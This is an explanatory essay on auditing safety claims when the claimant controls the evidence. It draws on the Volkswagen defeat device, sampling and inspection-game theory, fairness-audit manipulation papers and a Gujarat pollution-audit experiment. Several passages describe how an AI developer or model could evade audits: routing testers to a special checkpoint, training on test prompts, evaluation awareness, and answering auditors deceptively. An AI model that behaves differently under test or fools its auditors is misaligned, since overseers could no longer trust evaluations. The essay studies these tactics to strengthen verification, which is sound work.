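# Third-party verification of safety claims when the claimant controls the data

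## What it means to check a claim when the claimant holds the data

In third-party verification, someone other than the party making a claim checks it. Outsiders have reason to check many safety claims. A carmaker certifies that its engines meet a pollution limit, a drug company reports that its trial found no serious side effects, a state declares how much nuclear material it holds, and an AI developer announces that its system will not help anyone build a weapon. In each case the party making the claim, here called the claimant, also holds most of the records that could show the claim to be false. It ran the tests, and it usually decides who sees the records. The auditor is the outside party that checks the claim and reports to someone besides the claimant.

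When the claimant holds the data, an auditor gets much of its evidence from the party it might have to contradict. Volkswagen's diesel cars show that this arrangement can fail badly even when the auditor is a regulator with legal powers and its own laboratory.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A manufacturer selling cars in the United States must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the cars meet federal emission limits. California has its own regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Diesels have difficulty meeting limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to ozone and fine particles in the air. The certification test runs the car in place on a set of rollers called a dynamometer, following a fixed schedule of speeds called a drive cycle. The standard cycles are public, so manufacturers know in advance how the test will go.

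The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads. The engineers fitted three cars with a portable instrument that samples exhaust during driving and drove them over set routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). A later presentation by West Virginia University (2019) identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and gives the project's award as about $69,000. The two Volkswagens also went through the certification cycle at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. The limit for all three cars was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

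| Average NOx, grams per km | VW Jetta | VW Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Urban, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Rural, uphill and downhill | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| Urban, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| Urban, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed near the limit everywhere except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

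Thompson and colleagues tried to rule out ordinary explanations for the high emissions. They ran the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment, and the two NOx readings agreed to within about 10% in each phase of the certification cycle. They scanned the cars for fault codes and found none. All the road runs began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, since exhaust treatment works poorly from cold. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it dropped below the limit on flat stretches in cruise control, so its exhaust treatment was evidently able to work.

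Even so, the engineers did not accuse anyone. They suggested that the Passat might have an undersized catalyst, or might use little of the fluid that neutralises NOx so that owners had to refill it less often. They limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a press release of January 2017, describes software that recognised the published drive cycles. When the car's inputs matched a cycle, the software ran the emission controls in a mode that met the standard. Otherwise it cut them back, and NOx rose to as much as 40 times the limit. In 2014 the engineers added steering-wheel angle to help the software detect when the car was on test rollers. They installed the change in cars already on the road through software updates, which regulators and customers were led to believe would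 improve durability and emissions.

After the West Virginia study, CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. For more than 18 months, according to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees answered with test results, data and presentations meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults. When the department gave this account, its charges against six individuals were only accusations, but the company had agreed to plead guilty, including to obstruction of justice for destroying documents. CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015), a letter sent to the company two months later, dates Volkswagen's admission of the device to the two agencies to 3 September 2015. The agencies went public on 18 September, and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of cars at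 roughly 482,000.

### How control of the data misleads an auditor

The laboratory figures were real. CARB tested the two cars at its own facility, and they met the standard because they ran clean on the rollers. Searching the certification results for invented numbers would not have revealed the fraud.

Fabrication, the invention or alteration of a record, is only one way a claimant who controls the data can mislead, though it is the one most people worry about. It is risky for the claimant because it leaves a false statement in the file, which anyone with a second source for the same fact can expose. Volkswagen's account of its software update was such a statement.

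A claimant can often mislead a verifier by handing over true records and leaving out the damaging ones. CARB complained in its letter that Volkswagen's certification applications for its larger 3.0-litre diesels neither described nor justified a defeat device, the legal term for software or hardware that weakens emission controls in normal use. Such an application would mislead even if every figure in it were accurate.

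A claimant can also prepare a special version of its product for the test. Volkswagen built one into the diesel cars it sold, as a mode that switched on automatically during emissions tests. An AI developer could do this more easily. Its system usually runs on computers it controls, so it could send outside testers to a more cautious version than its customers get.

Scope and timing matter too. Regulators wrote the drive cycle, but knowing it helped Volkswagen almost as much as writing it would have. In AI, the claimant often sets the terms of the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes this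 more mildly in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), saying that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. That may well be sensible engineering, but it also lets a developer worried about one particular capability schedule the assessment before that capability appears, or leave the capability out of the terms.

Publication was the one thing Volkswagen could not control, because it had not paid for the West Virginia study. If it had commissioned the same measurements under a confidentiality clause, the results might never have been published. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to an AI company's non-public information typically comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. They add that readers can rarely tell from what companies publish whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

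All five methods can be deliberate, but a claimant's records can also be wrong, or seem wrong, without any deceit. The Jetta's NOx rose by 19% to 97% in runs when the car was burning soot off its particle filter, as it normally does from time to time, and Thompson and colleagues noted that heavier traffic made the largest of these increases harder to interpret. An auditor has to allow for such effects, but they don't explain the Jetta's high emissions, since its highway run without filter cleaning still came in at 0.41 grams per kilometre, more than nine times the limit. AI testing is also prone to honest mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who re-run a developer's tests may find programming errors in the original, results that shift with small changes of wording, or unnoticed bias in the scoring methods.

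Error and deceit call for different checks. Someone who made an honest mistake has no reason to defend it, and carefully rechecking the same records will often reveal it. A deceitful claimant responds to questions by producing more records, as Volkswagen did, so the auditor needs evidence that the claimant did not supply. But an auditor seldom knows at the start which it faces. The two agencies spent well over a year working with Volkswagen to find a technical cause for the discrepancy, when the company already knew the answer. Their approach was reasonable for an engineering problem, but it gave the company time.

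### Correctness and completeness

A claimant's declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything that bears on the claim. Volkswagen reported its cars' laboratory emissions correctly, but its declaration was incomplete because it omitted the software that made those results irrelevant to emissions on the road.

Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete. To check correctness, the auditor can test each item on the list. To check completeness, the auditor has to find items missing from a list that the claimant wrote. Confirming every declared item does not establish completeness, because a single undeclared item disproves it. How far sampling can narrow this gap is a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on who draws the sample.

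Safety claims nearly always depend on the evidence being complete, even when they look like plain statements of fact. "The drug caused no serious side effects in our trial" is reassuring only if there was no second trial. Similarly, an AI developer's test result means much less if it was the best of six attempts.

### The ladder of evidence

An auditor's evidence for a claim can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest: the claimant's statement, documents, raw data that the claimant supplies, re-performance, and an independent channel. The evidence is stronger when the auditor has to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues use the same idea in their proposed AI Assurance Levels for grading audits of AI companies.

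Following one claim through every rung helps show how useful each rung is. Suppose an AI developer announces, "Our model refuses 99% of dangerous requests." A model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at a given moment in training. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect or modify the model's internals, such as its weights.

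At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only the developer's statement and cannot tell whether the developer ran a test. If it did, the auditor does not know what the developer counted as dangerous or as a refusal, or which checkpoint it tested.

Documents let an auditor check part of a safety claim. If the developer hands over a test report with the results (990 refusals out of 1,000 dangerous requests), a definition of each term, and the name of the checkpoint, the auditor can ask whether the test measures the right thing. For example, the requests might all be too crude for a competent criminal to send. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review and concedes that it cannot catch errors that arise only when the test is run. It also cannot establish that the reported run took place or that it was the only run.

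An auditor with the raw data, meaning all 1,000 requests and the model's full replies, can rescore the replies. The auditor might discover that the developer's scoring program looked for an apology in the first line, and so counted as refusals several replies that apologised and then gave the instructions anyway. Rescoring catches many honest errors, but it can miss omitted records. Suppose the developer really sent 1,100 requests and the model complied with 110 of them, a refusal rate of 90%. If the developer deletes 100 of those 110 failures, the remaining 1,000 records are all genuine, but 990 of them are refusals, so the refusal rate rises to 99%.

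Re-performance means that the auditor repeats the test instead of reading about it. The auditor sends the same 1,000 requests to the model and counts the refusals, for which black-box access is enough. This will expose invented results, provided the developer can supply a nearly identical version of the model, the exact wording of the requests and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum describes this combination as often difficult to achieve. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a small difference between the two counts means little.

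A matching count can still mislead, for the same reason CARB's laboratory test did. That test was a re-performance by a regulator on its own equipment, and both cars passed. The developer may have trained the model on the test requests, so that it refuses them but complies when someone rephrases them. The model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave more cautiously. Or the developer may have connected the auditor to a different checkpoint from the one customers use. White-box access only partly helps with this last problem, because an auditor that examines a set of weights still needs a way to tell whether the public is being served by the same weights.

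The strongest check uses an independent channel, a source of evidence that the claimant cannot edit. For Volkswagen, this was an instrument that measured exhaust emissions on the road, outside the test conditions the software was written to recognize. For the refusal claim, the auditor could write its own requests and send them through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot connect with it. The auditor needs both new requests and customer accounts. If it sends new requests to a model the developer has set aside for testing, it cannot detect whether customers get a different version. If it sends old requests through a customer account, the model may have been trained on them. This channel is still less independent than testing a car in the auditor's possession, because the developer runs the model and can change it the day after the audit. Volkswagen's software updates suggest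 that cars are not fully protected from later changes either.

Even when an auditor runs its own tests, a safety claim can still be false, mostly because of what the tests cover. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of blunt harmful requests and 60% of those disguised as fiction or homework. If 2% of the auditor's requests are disguised, the overall refusal rate is 99.1%, which supports a claim of 99%. If half are disguised, the rate falls to about 80%. Both measurements are accurate, but the model has no single refusal rate until someone specifies who is asking and how. Similarly, the Passat's emissions were within the limit on a flat highway at constant speed but many times over it in city traffic.

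An independent measurement can also leave the cause of a discrepancy unknown. The West Virginia figures showed that two cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but either bad engineering or fraud could have explained the difference. Regulators settled the question only after they had questioned the company, run their own tests and finally obtained its admission. CARB then warned all manufacturers, in September 2015, that it would add a new kind of screening to the standard cycles. By November it had written to Volkswagen that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with 3.0-litre engines had behaved on these non-traditional cycles in the same way as the cars in the original scandal.

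## What theory says can be inferred from data the claimant selects

An auditor that cannot check every record checks a sample and generalises from it. If it draws the sample at random from a complete list, it can use elementary probability to work out how much it may conclude. If the claimant wrote the list, or can change its answers after seeing the questions, the same calculation can lead to unjustified confidence.

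### Random samples

Suppose a file holds N records, of which r are false, and the auditor draws n of them at random. Assume for now that it recognises a false record on sight. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The auditor could draw C(N, n) different samples, all equally likely, and C(N − r, n) of them contain no false record. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

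1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n).

In a large file, each draw has roughly the same chance, r/N, of hitting a false record, so the formula is approximately 1 − (1 − r/N)^n. If 1% of the records are false, the auditor misses them all with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The table gives, for other cases, the number of draws an auditor needs from a large file.

| Share of records that are false | 10% chance of catching one | 50% chance | 95% chance |
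|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 11 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 2,995 |

The number of draws an auditor needs depends mainly on how rare the false records are and hardly at all on the size of the file. If 1% of records are false, 299 draws are enough whether the file holds a hundred thousand records or a billion, and the exact formula gives 258 for a file of only 1,000. If only one record in a file of 1,000 is false, 299 draws have a 29.9% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread faults but likely to miss a single concealed accident, even one important enough to change the conclusion. The auditor also needs more draws if it sometimes fails to recognise a false record. When 1% of records are false, an auditor that recognises only half of them needs 598 draws instead of 299.

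Now suppose the claimant removes the r bad records before handing over the file. The auditor's file then contains no false records and every sample from it is clean, so the chance of catching anything is zero for every n, even if the auditor reads the whole file. The AI developer in the earlier example did this when it deleted 100 failures from its 1,100 test records.

Random sampling becomes effective again when the auditor gets the list from a source other than the developer. Suppose a cloud company's billing log shows that the developer sent 1,100 requests, and the auditor asks the developer for the replies to a random sample of them. If 100 replies are missing, a sample of 32 has a more than 95% chance of including a request with no reply on file. The developer could forge the missing replies, but those would be false statements that the auditor can test. Nuclear inspectors also need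 outside evidence because each state writes its own inventory.

### Deterrence

An auditor that mainly wants to deter cheating can use far fewer draws. In the simplest inspection game, a claimant that cheats gains g if undetected and loses P if caught. If the detection probability is p, cheating earns (1 − p)g − pP on average, which is negative once p exceeds g/(g + P). If the gain is 1 and the penalty 9, the threshold is 10%, and with 1% false records 11 draws are enough. If the penalty only equals the gain, the threshold rises to 50% and the auditor needs 69 draws.

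The figure of 11 draws assumes that the claimant falsifies 1% of its records, but a clever claimant would falsify as few as it could. If one false record in 1,000 brings the same gain, 11 draws catch it about 1% of the time, and the auditor needs more than 100 draws to restore the original chance of detection. Omission is a worse problem because, when the claimant has removed the bad records from the list, p is zero and no penalty P is large enough to deter cheating. The calculation also assumes that the claimant believes it will be penalized if caught and weighs the penalty rationally against the gain.

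*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim of inspection-game models as finding an inspection scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour. The field began with arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its spread to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. The survey treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to cases where an opponent chooses what the data will look like.

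When audits cost money, raising the penalty for cheating can leave the amount of cheating unchanged. Suppose a full audit costs the auditor c and always exposes cheating, while undetected cheating causes the auditor a loss of L. The claimant gains g from undetected cheating and pays a penalty P if caught. If each side must choose without seeing the other's choice, neither can settle on a fixed policy, because an auditor that expects honesty will not audit and a claimant that expects no audit will cheat. In equilibrium, both randomise. The auditor audits with probability g/(g + P), which leaves the claimant indifferent, and the claimant cheats with probability c/L, which leaves the auditor indifferent. With c = 1 and L = 20, the claimant cheats 5% of the time. Raising the penalty makes audits rarer but does not change the cheating rate, which depends only on c and L.

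The auditor does better if it can announce and commit to an audit rate slightly above g/(g + P), because honesty is then the claimant's best response. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. The commitment is hard to keep because once everyone is honest, each audit looks like a waste of money.

A claimant can also exploit the timing of inspections if it can tell when they happen. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem in 1962 using a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9. If the claimant cannot tell when the inspection happens, the inspector can choose the period by coin flip and catch half of all violations, far more than the 10% it needs. If the claimant can tell, it may wait to see whether the inspector uses its inspection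 in the first period and, if so, cheat safely in the second. A developer could do the same once it knows its only audit is over. The inspector's best plan is to inspect the first period with probability 1/11. Cheating at once then earns 10/11 − 9/11 = 1/11 on average, and waiting to cheat only if the inspection has been used also earns 1/11. The claimant therefore comes out slightly ahead either way, even though the penalty is nine times the gain.

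### Silence as evidence

A claimant's refusal to disclose something can be informative. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out when buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose a product has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the score and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot forge it. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product has the average score of 50, every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The argument repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers treat silence as a score of zero. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, auditors would hardly need powers to demand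 data.

Buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence only if they know that the seller has a score. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered a manager who may or may not have any information. An honest manager with nothing to report also stays silent, so silence no longer proves bad news, and managers with bad news can pass as uninformed.

In the example, let p be the probability that the seller has a score. The seller discloses any score above a threshold t, where t equals the average score that buyers infer from silence. This gives t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that the seller has tested the product, sellers hide every score below about 41. At 90%, they hide scores below about 24. Even at 99%, they can hide scores below about 9, which are the results that matter most for a safety claim.

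Knowing which tests the claimant ran, and how many, therefore helps an auditor a good deal, even before it sees any results. If a claimant has six independent results on this scale and reports only the best, the reported score will average 86, although a typical score is 50. An auditor who knows there were six can discount the 86 or ask for the other five.

### Models whose owners can change the answers

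An auditor can get new records from an AI system on demand instead of relying on the claimant's list, but the owner runs the system and may alter what the auditor sees. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, programs that return a yes-or-no decision such as whether to grant a loan. The usual measure is demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that nobody can detect from a single explanation that a company is lying about why it made a decision, even if the explanation has to fit both the customer's data and the decision. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their shoes. The company computes its real decision about a customer, builds a second model that uses only permitted features and reaches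 the same decision for that customer, and then explains the second model. Half of all possible yes-or-no models on the permitted features agree with the company about any one customer, so it has many to choose from.

Comparing customers works better, because if two people match on every permitted feature and get different decisions, the company must have used something else. Every model that relies on forbidden features has at least one such pair, but in the worst case an auditor would have to try every possible input to find it. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common these pairs are by training 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They replaced each customer's age, employment, foreigner status, and combined sex and personal status with another customer's. Swapping all four features changed the decision in 4.25% of trials, and swapping only sex and personal status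 changed it in 0.27%. They calculated that an auditor must test 160 and 2,555 pairs, respectively, to be 99% confident of finding one that gets different decisions. By the sampling formula, those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and about 107 and 1,704 pairs are enough for 99%.

A regulator could run that many tests, provided the company responds to test profiles as it does to real ones. But the definition of discrimination is narrow. A lender that ignores race but relies on postcode would have no such pairs, however unequal its decisions.

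*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers truthfully during the audit, then switches to another model that agrees with every answer it gave. Random sampling can estimate the audited model's gap between groups to within ε using a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², but it does not protect against the switch. If one group has 2n members and the auditor has queried n of them, the company can decide the other n cases however it likes and shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

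Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays within ε of the truth for every model that fits the recorded answers. To get such an estimate with few queries, the auditor has to know what family of models the company uses. For example, if the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income, and there are 1,000 possible incomes, ten queries that each halve the remaining range will locate the cutoff and determine every other decision. For any finite family, Yan and Zhang give a procedure that needs the fewest worst-case queries of any deterministic method, but the computation is intractable for large families.

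More flexible model families remove this advantage. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a family that can produce any pattern of answers. The auditor then can't infer one answer from another, and the paper proves that no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. Demographic parity ranges from −1 to 1, a span of 2. After the audit, the company can still change its model's demographic parity within a span of 2 minus the sum of the fractions of the two groups that the auditor queried. If the auditor queried 10% of each group, that span is 1.8. An auditor that doesn't know the model family is in the same position.

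Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any training set up to a certain size and still perform well elsewhere, as many modern models do. Their experiments on three datasets support the link between flexibility and room for manipulation. On the larger datasets, linear models left the company little room and more flexible models left it more. But these are worst cases, and the extension assumes that the model family includes one that matches the audited answers and otherwise decides almost entirely by group membership. A lender that used such a model would lose money.

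Both papers assume that the company never contradicts an answer it gave in the audit, because the auditor could ask the same question again. That assumption is reasonable for a credit decision, but a chatbot's replies vary between runs, so its developer has more freedom than these theorems allow.

### Lying during the audit

A company can also give the auditor false answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers the worst case, in which the company receives all the queries at once and knows that they come from an auditor. This is plausible for an official audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the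 same searches and deleted the ads that came up.

To detect false answers, the auditor relies on a prior idea of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this offers no protection if the company knows what the auditor expects, because the company can choose answers that are both fair and plausible. If no such answers existed, the auditor could have concluded that the company was unfair without asking anything. A public test set therefore gives no protection against a company willing to lie.

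A private set of cases with known correct answers can help an auditor detect a company that manipulates its answers to appear fair. The company may have to turn some correct decisions into wrong ones, and the auditor can count the errors. The chance of detection depends on the number of queries and on two distances: δ, how far the correct answers are from the nearest set that would count as fair, and τ, how much error the auditor tolerates from an honest company. Detection is certain if δ equals τ and impossible if δ is zero. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' proof requires that an honest company always falls within the tolerance. They also treat all models within the tolerance as equally likely, because the auditor has no information that favors one over another.

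They then tested the idea on census employment data and photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points by using ordinary techniques for making models fairer, but only on the auditor's queries. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 reduced the gap a company could hide to zero in only one of four cases. In that case the model judged whether people were smiling, an easy task on which an honest company makes few mistakes.

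This defence would probably be weaker still for a test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A lender has to get some applicants wrong to fake equal treatment, but a developer that fakes a refusal gives the answer the auditor considers correct, so there is no error to count and δ is effectively zero.

A company that knows which questions count toward an audit needs to change very few answers. If 400 queries are split evenly between two groups and the gap between the groups' rates is one percentage point over the limit, each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, so two changes are enough to bring the gap down to the limit. Godinot and colleagues let the auditor plant control questions, called canaries, whose true answers it has already obtained, for instance through the service the public uses. If the auditor plants k canaries, the company alters m of n answers, and each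 canary has probability q of passing for an ordinary question, the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. This is the sampling formula adjusted for the chance that the company recognizes a canary. With q = 0.8 and five canaries, the auditor detects the two changes about 2% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues hide the audit inside a larger set of questions to force the company to change more answers. The two sides agree on the set, and the company answers every question and cryptographically commits to its answers. The auditor then fetches a random subset by private information retrieval, which allows someone to read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. In a simulation with COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a company trying to hide half of its racial gap changed 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in the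 hidden one. With fifty canaries, the auditor caught the company 68% of the time in the ordinary audit and 90% in the hidden one. On a dataset of online posts where the smaller group made up only 8%, the auditor caught it less than 3% of the time in either audit.

The improvement is less secure than it looks, because the theorem gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with high probability, and fewer might also pass. The company that made 156 changes removed its entire gap to protect itself against an unlucky draw. By the same arithmetic, about 78 changes, or 2.8% of the answers, would have brought the gap down to the limit. That is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would have been no more likely to detect the changes. But with its gap at the limit, the company would have failed the audit itself about half the time.

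*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming a limit on how often the owner lies. The auditor compares members of different groups, and the owner may start corrupting answers when the auditor's running estimate looks bad. If the chance of corruption stays below one half, the auditor needs about as many queries as with an honest owner, plus a number that depends on how often the owner lies. The theorem does not cover an owner that always lies about the damaging comparisons, and nothing obvious would keep a determined owner below the limit.

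A company that answers every question truthfully may still game the score. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study platforms that regulators judge by how much harmful content they recommend. If an automatic detector scores "I hate women" as more harmful than "I despise women", a platform can improve its score by showing the second post instead of the first. They propose grouping equivalent versions and giving each the worst score in its group. In their example, the platform passes if its average score is at most 0.20. The lowest-scoring harmful version gets 0.10, so the auditor can conclude only that harmful exposure is below 0.20/0.10, or 200%, which is no limit. With worst-in-group scoring, every harmful item gets at least 0.85, and the limit becomes 0.20/0.85, about 24%. A refusal test could do the same by counting a request as refused only if the model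 refuses every listed phrasing of it. The guarantee covers only versions on the published list, and they tested it on synthetic data.

All of these defences rely on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) drops that assumption and considers a platform that colludes with an auditor. A cryptographic proof that the auditor computed its result correctly does not help, because the auditor can feed in answers the model never gave. The proposed check uses several auditors reporting over many rounds and compares each auditor's new figures with its own history, because comparing auditors with one another would penalise an honest one whose questions happened to be unusual.

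## Experiments that changed who pays auditors and what they can see

Sampling formulas assume that the auditor wants the truth and reports what it finds. In practice, many auditors are paid by the party they check, which can hire someone else next year. Several research teams have tried to measure how much this matters, and the best of them did so by changing who hired and paid the auditor. Other teams have given auditors different kinds of access to an AI model with a secret known to the researchers, and counted how often the auditors found it.

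### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported the readings. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports.

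The prices suggest these safeguards did not work. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories in the study that hired their own auditor reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

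*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. Of the 473 factories that qualified for audits in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities, they chose 233 at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system.

Under the new rules, Duflo and colleagues drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to re-measure a random 20% of each auditor's readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks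 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which left average pay unchanged.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. They gave the auditors no warning and did not pass the results to the regulator. The table combines the estimates for all pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-measurement | Gap |
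|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors' reports omitted about two-thirds of the violations that the colleges found, compared with about one in seven under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

Auditors under the old system seem to have written down numbers that nobody would question. They reported soot and dust levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of factories. The colleges found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, so some false reports made factories look dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a measurement.

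Auditors may not have been responsible for the whole gap. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance but not the date of a backcheck, so they could have run their filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, much as Volkswagen's software did. But factories under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and their gap was only 5 points. Running the filters only for the audit also would not explain why the readings bunched just under the limit.

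Audit firms that worked under both systems reported differently under the new one, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest firms. There were nine such firms in the first year and 15 in the second. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower under the new system than under the old. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the re-measured pollution from each firm's readings, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

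The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

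Better-paid auditors wrote more accurate reports, but the new rules did little about missing ones. Each year, between 26% and 36% of factories in each group filed no audit, some because they disputed that they had to and others because they accepted the risk of a penalty. Some evidence suggests that the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to file under the old system.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fund, the higher fee, the backchecks or the accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose work nobody checks could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements,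 a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent them.

The researchers found weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors at factories under the old system also became more accurate after a recent backcheck, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too. These findings don't provide experimental support for adopting one part alone, such as a central fund without re-measurement.

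Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package cost about $1,300 extra per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the backcheckers might start colluding with the auditors.

### When the auditor has to use judgement

A second team can repeat a pollution reading, but much of an auditor's work is harder to check, such as deciding whether a company's accounts are fair or whether a safety test was realistic. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue from the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s that most auditors who favour a client do not realise it. They describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressure to please the client builds up gradually, each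 small concession seems justified, and auditors come to believe their own slanted conclusions. If the researchers are right, an auditor's sincere assurance that it is independent is very weak evidence that it is.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this theory on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to approve the company's figures. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts on average, and those working for the investor approved 21%. When the auditors worked out the correct figures themselves, the first group's figures were also somewhat more favourable to the company, but that difference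 was not statistically significant.

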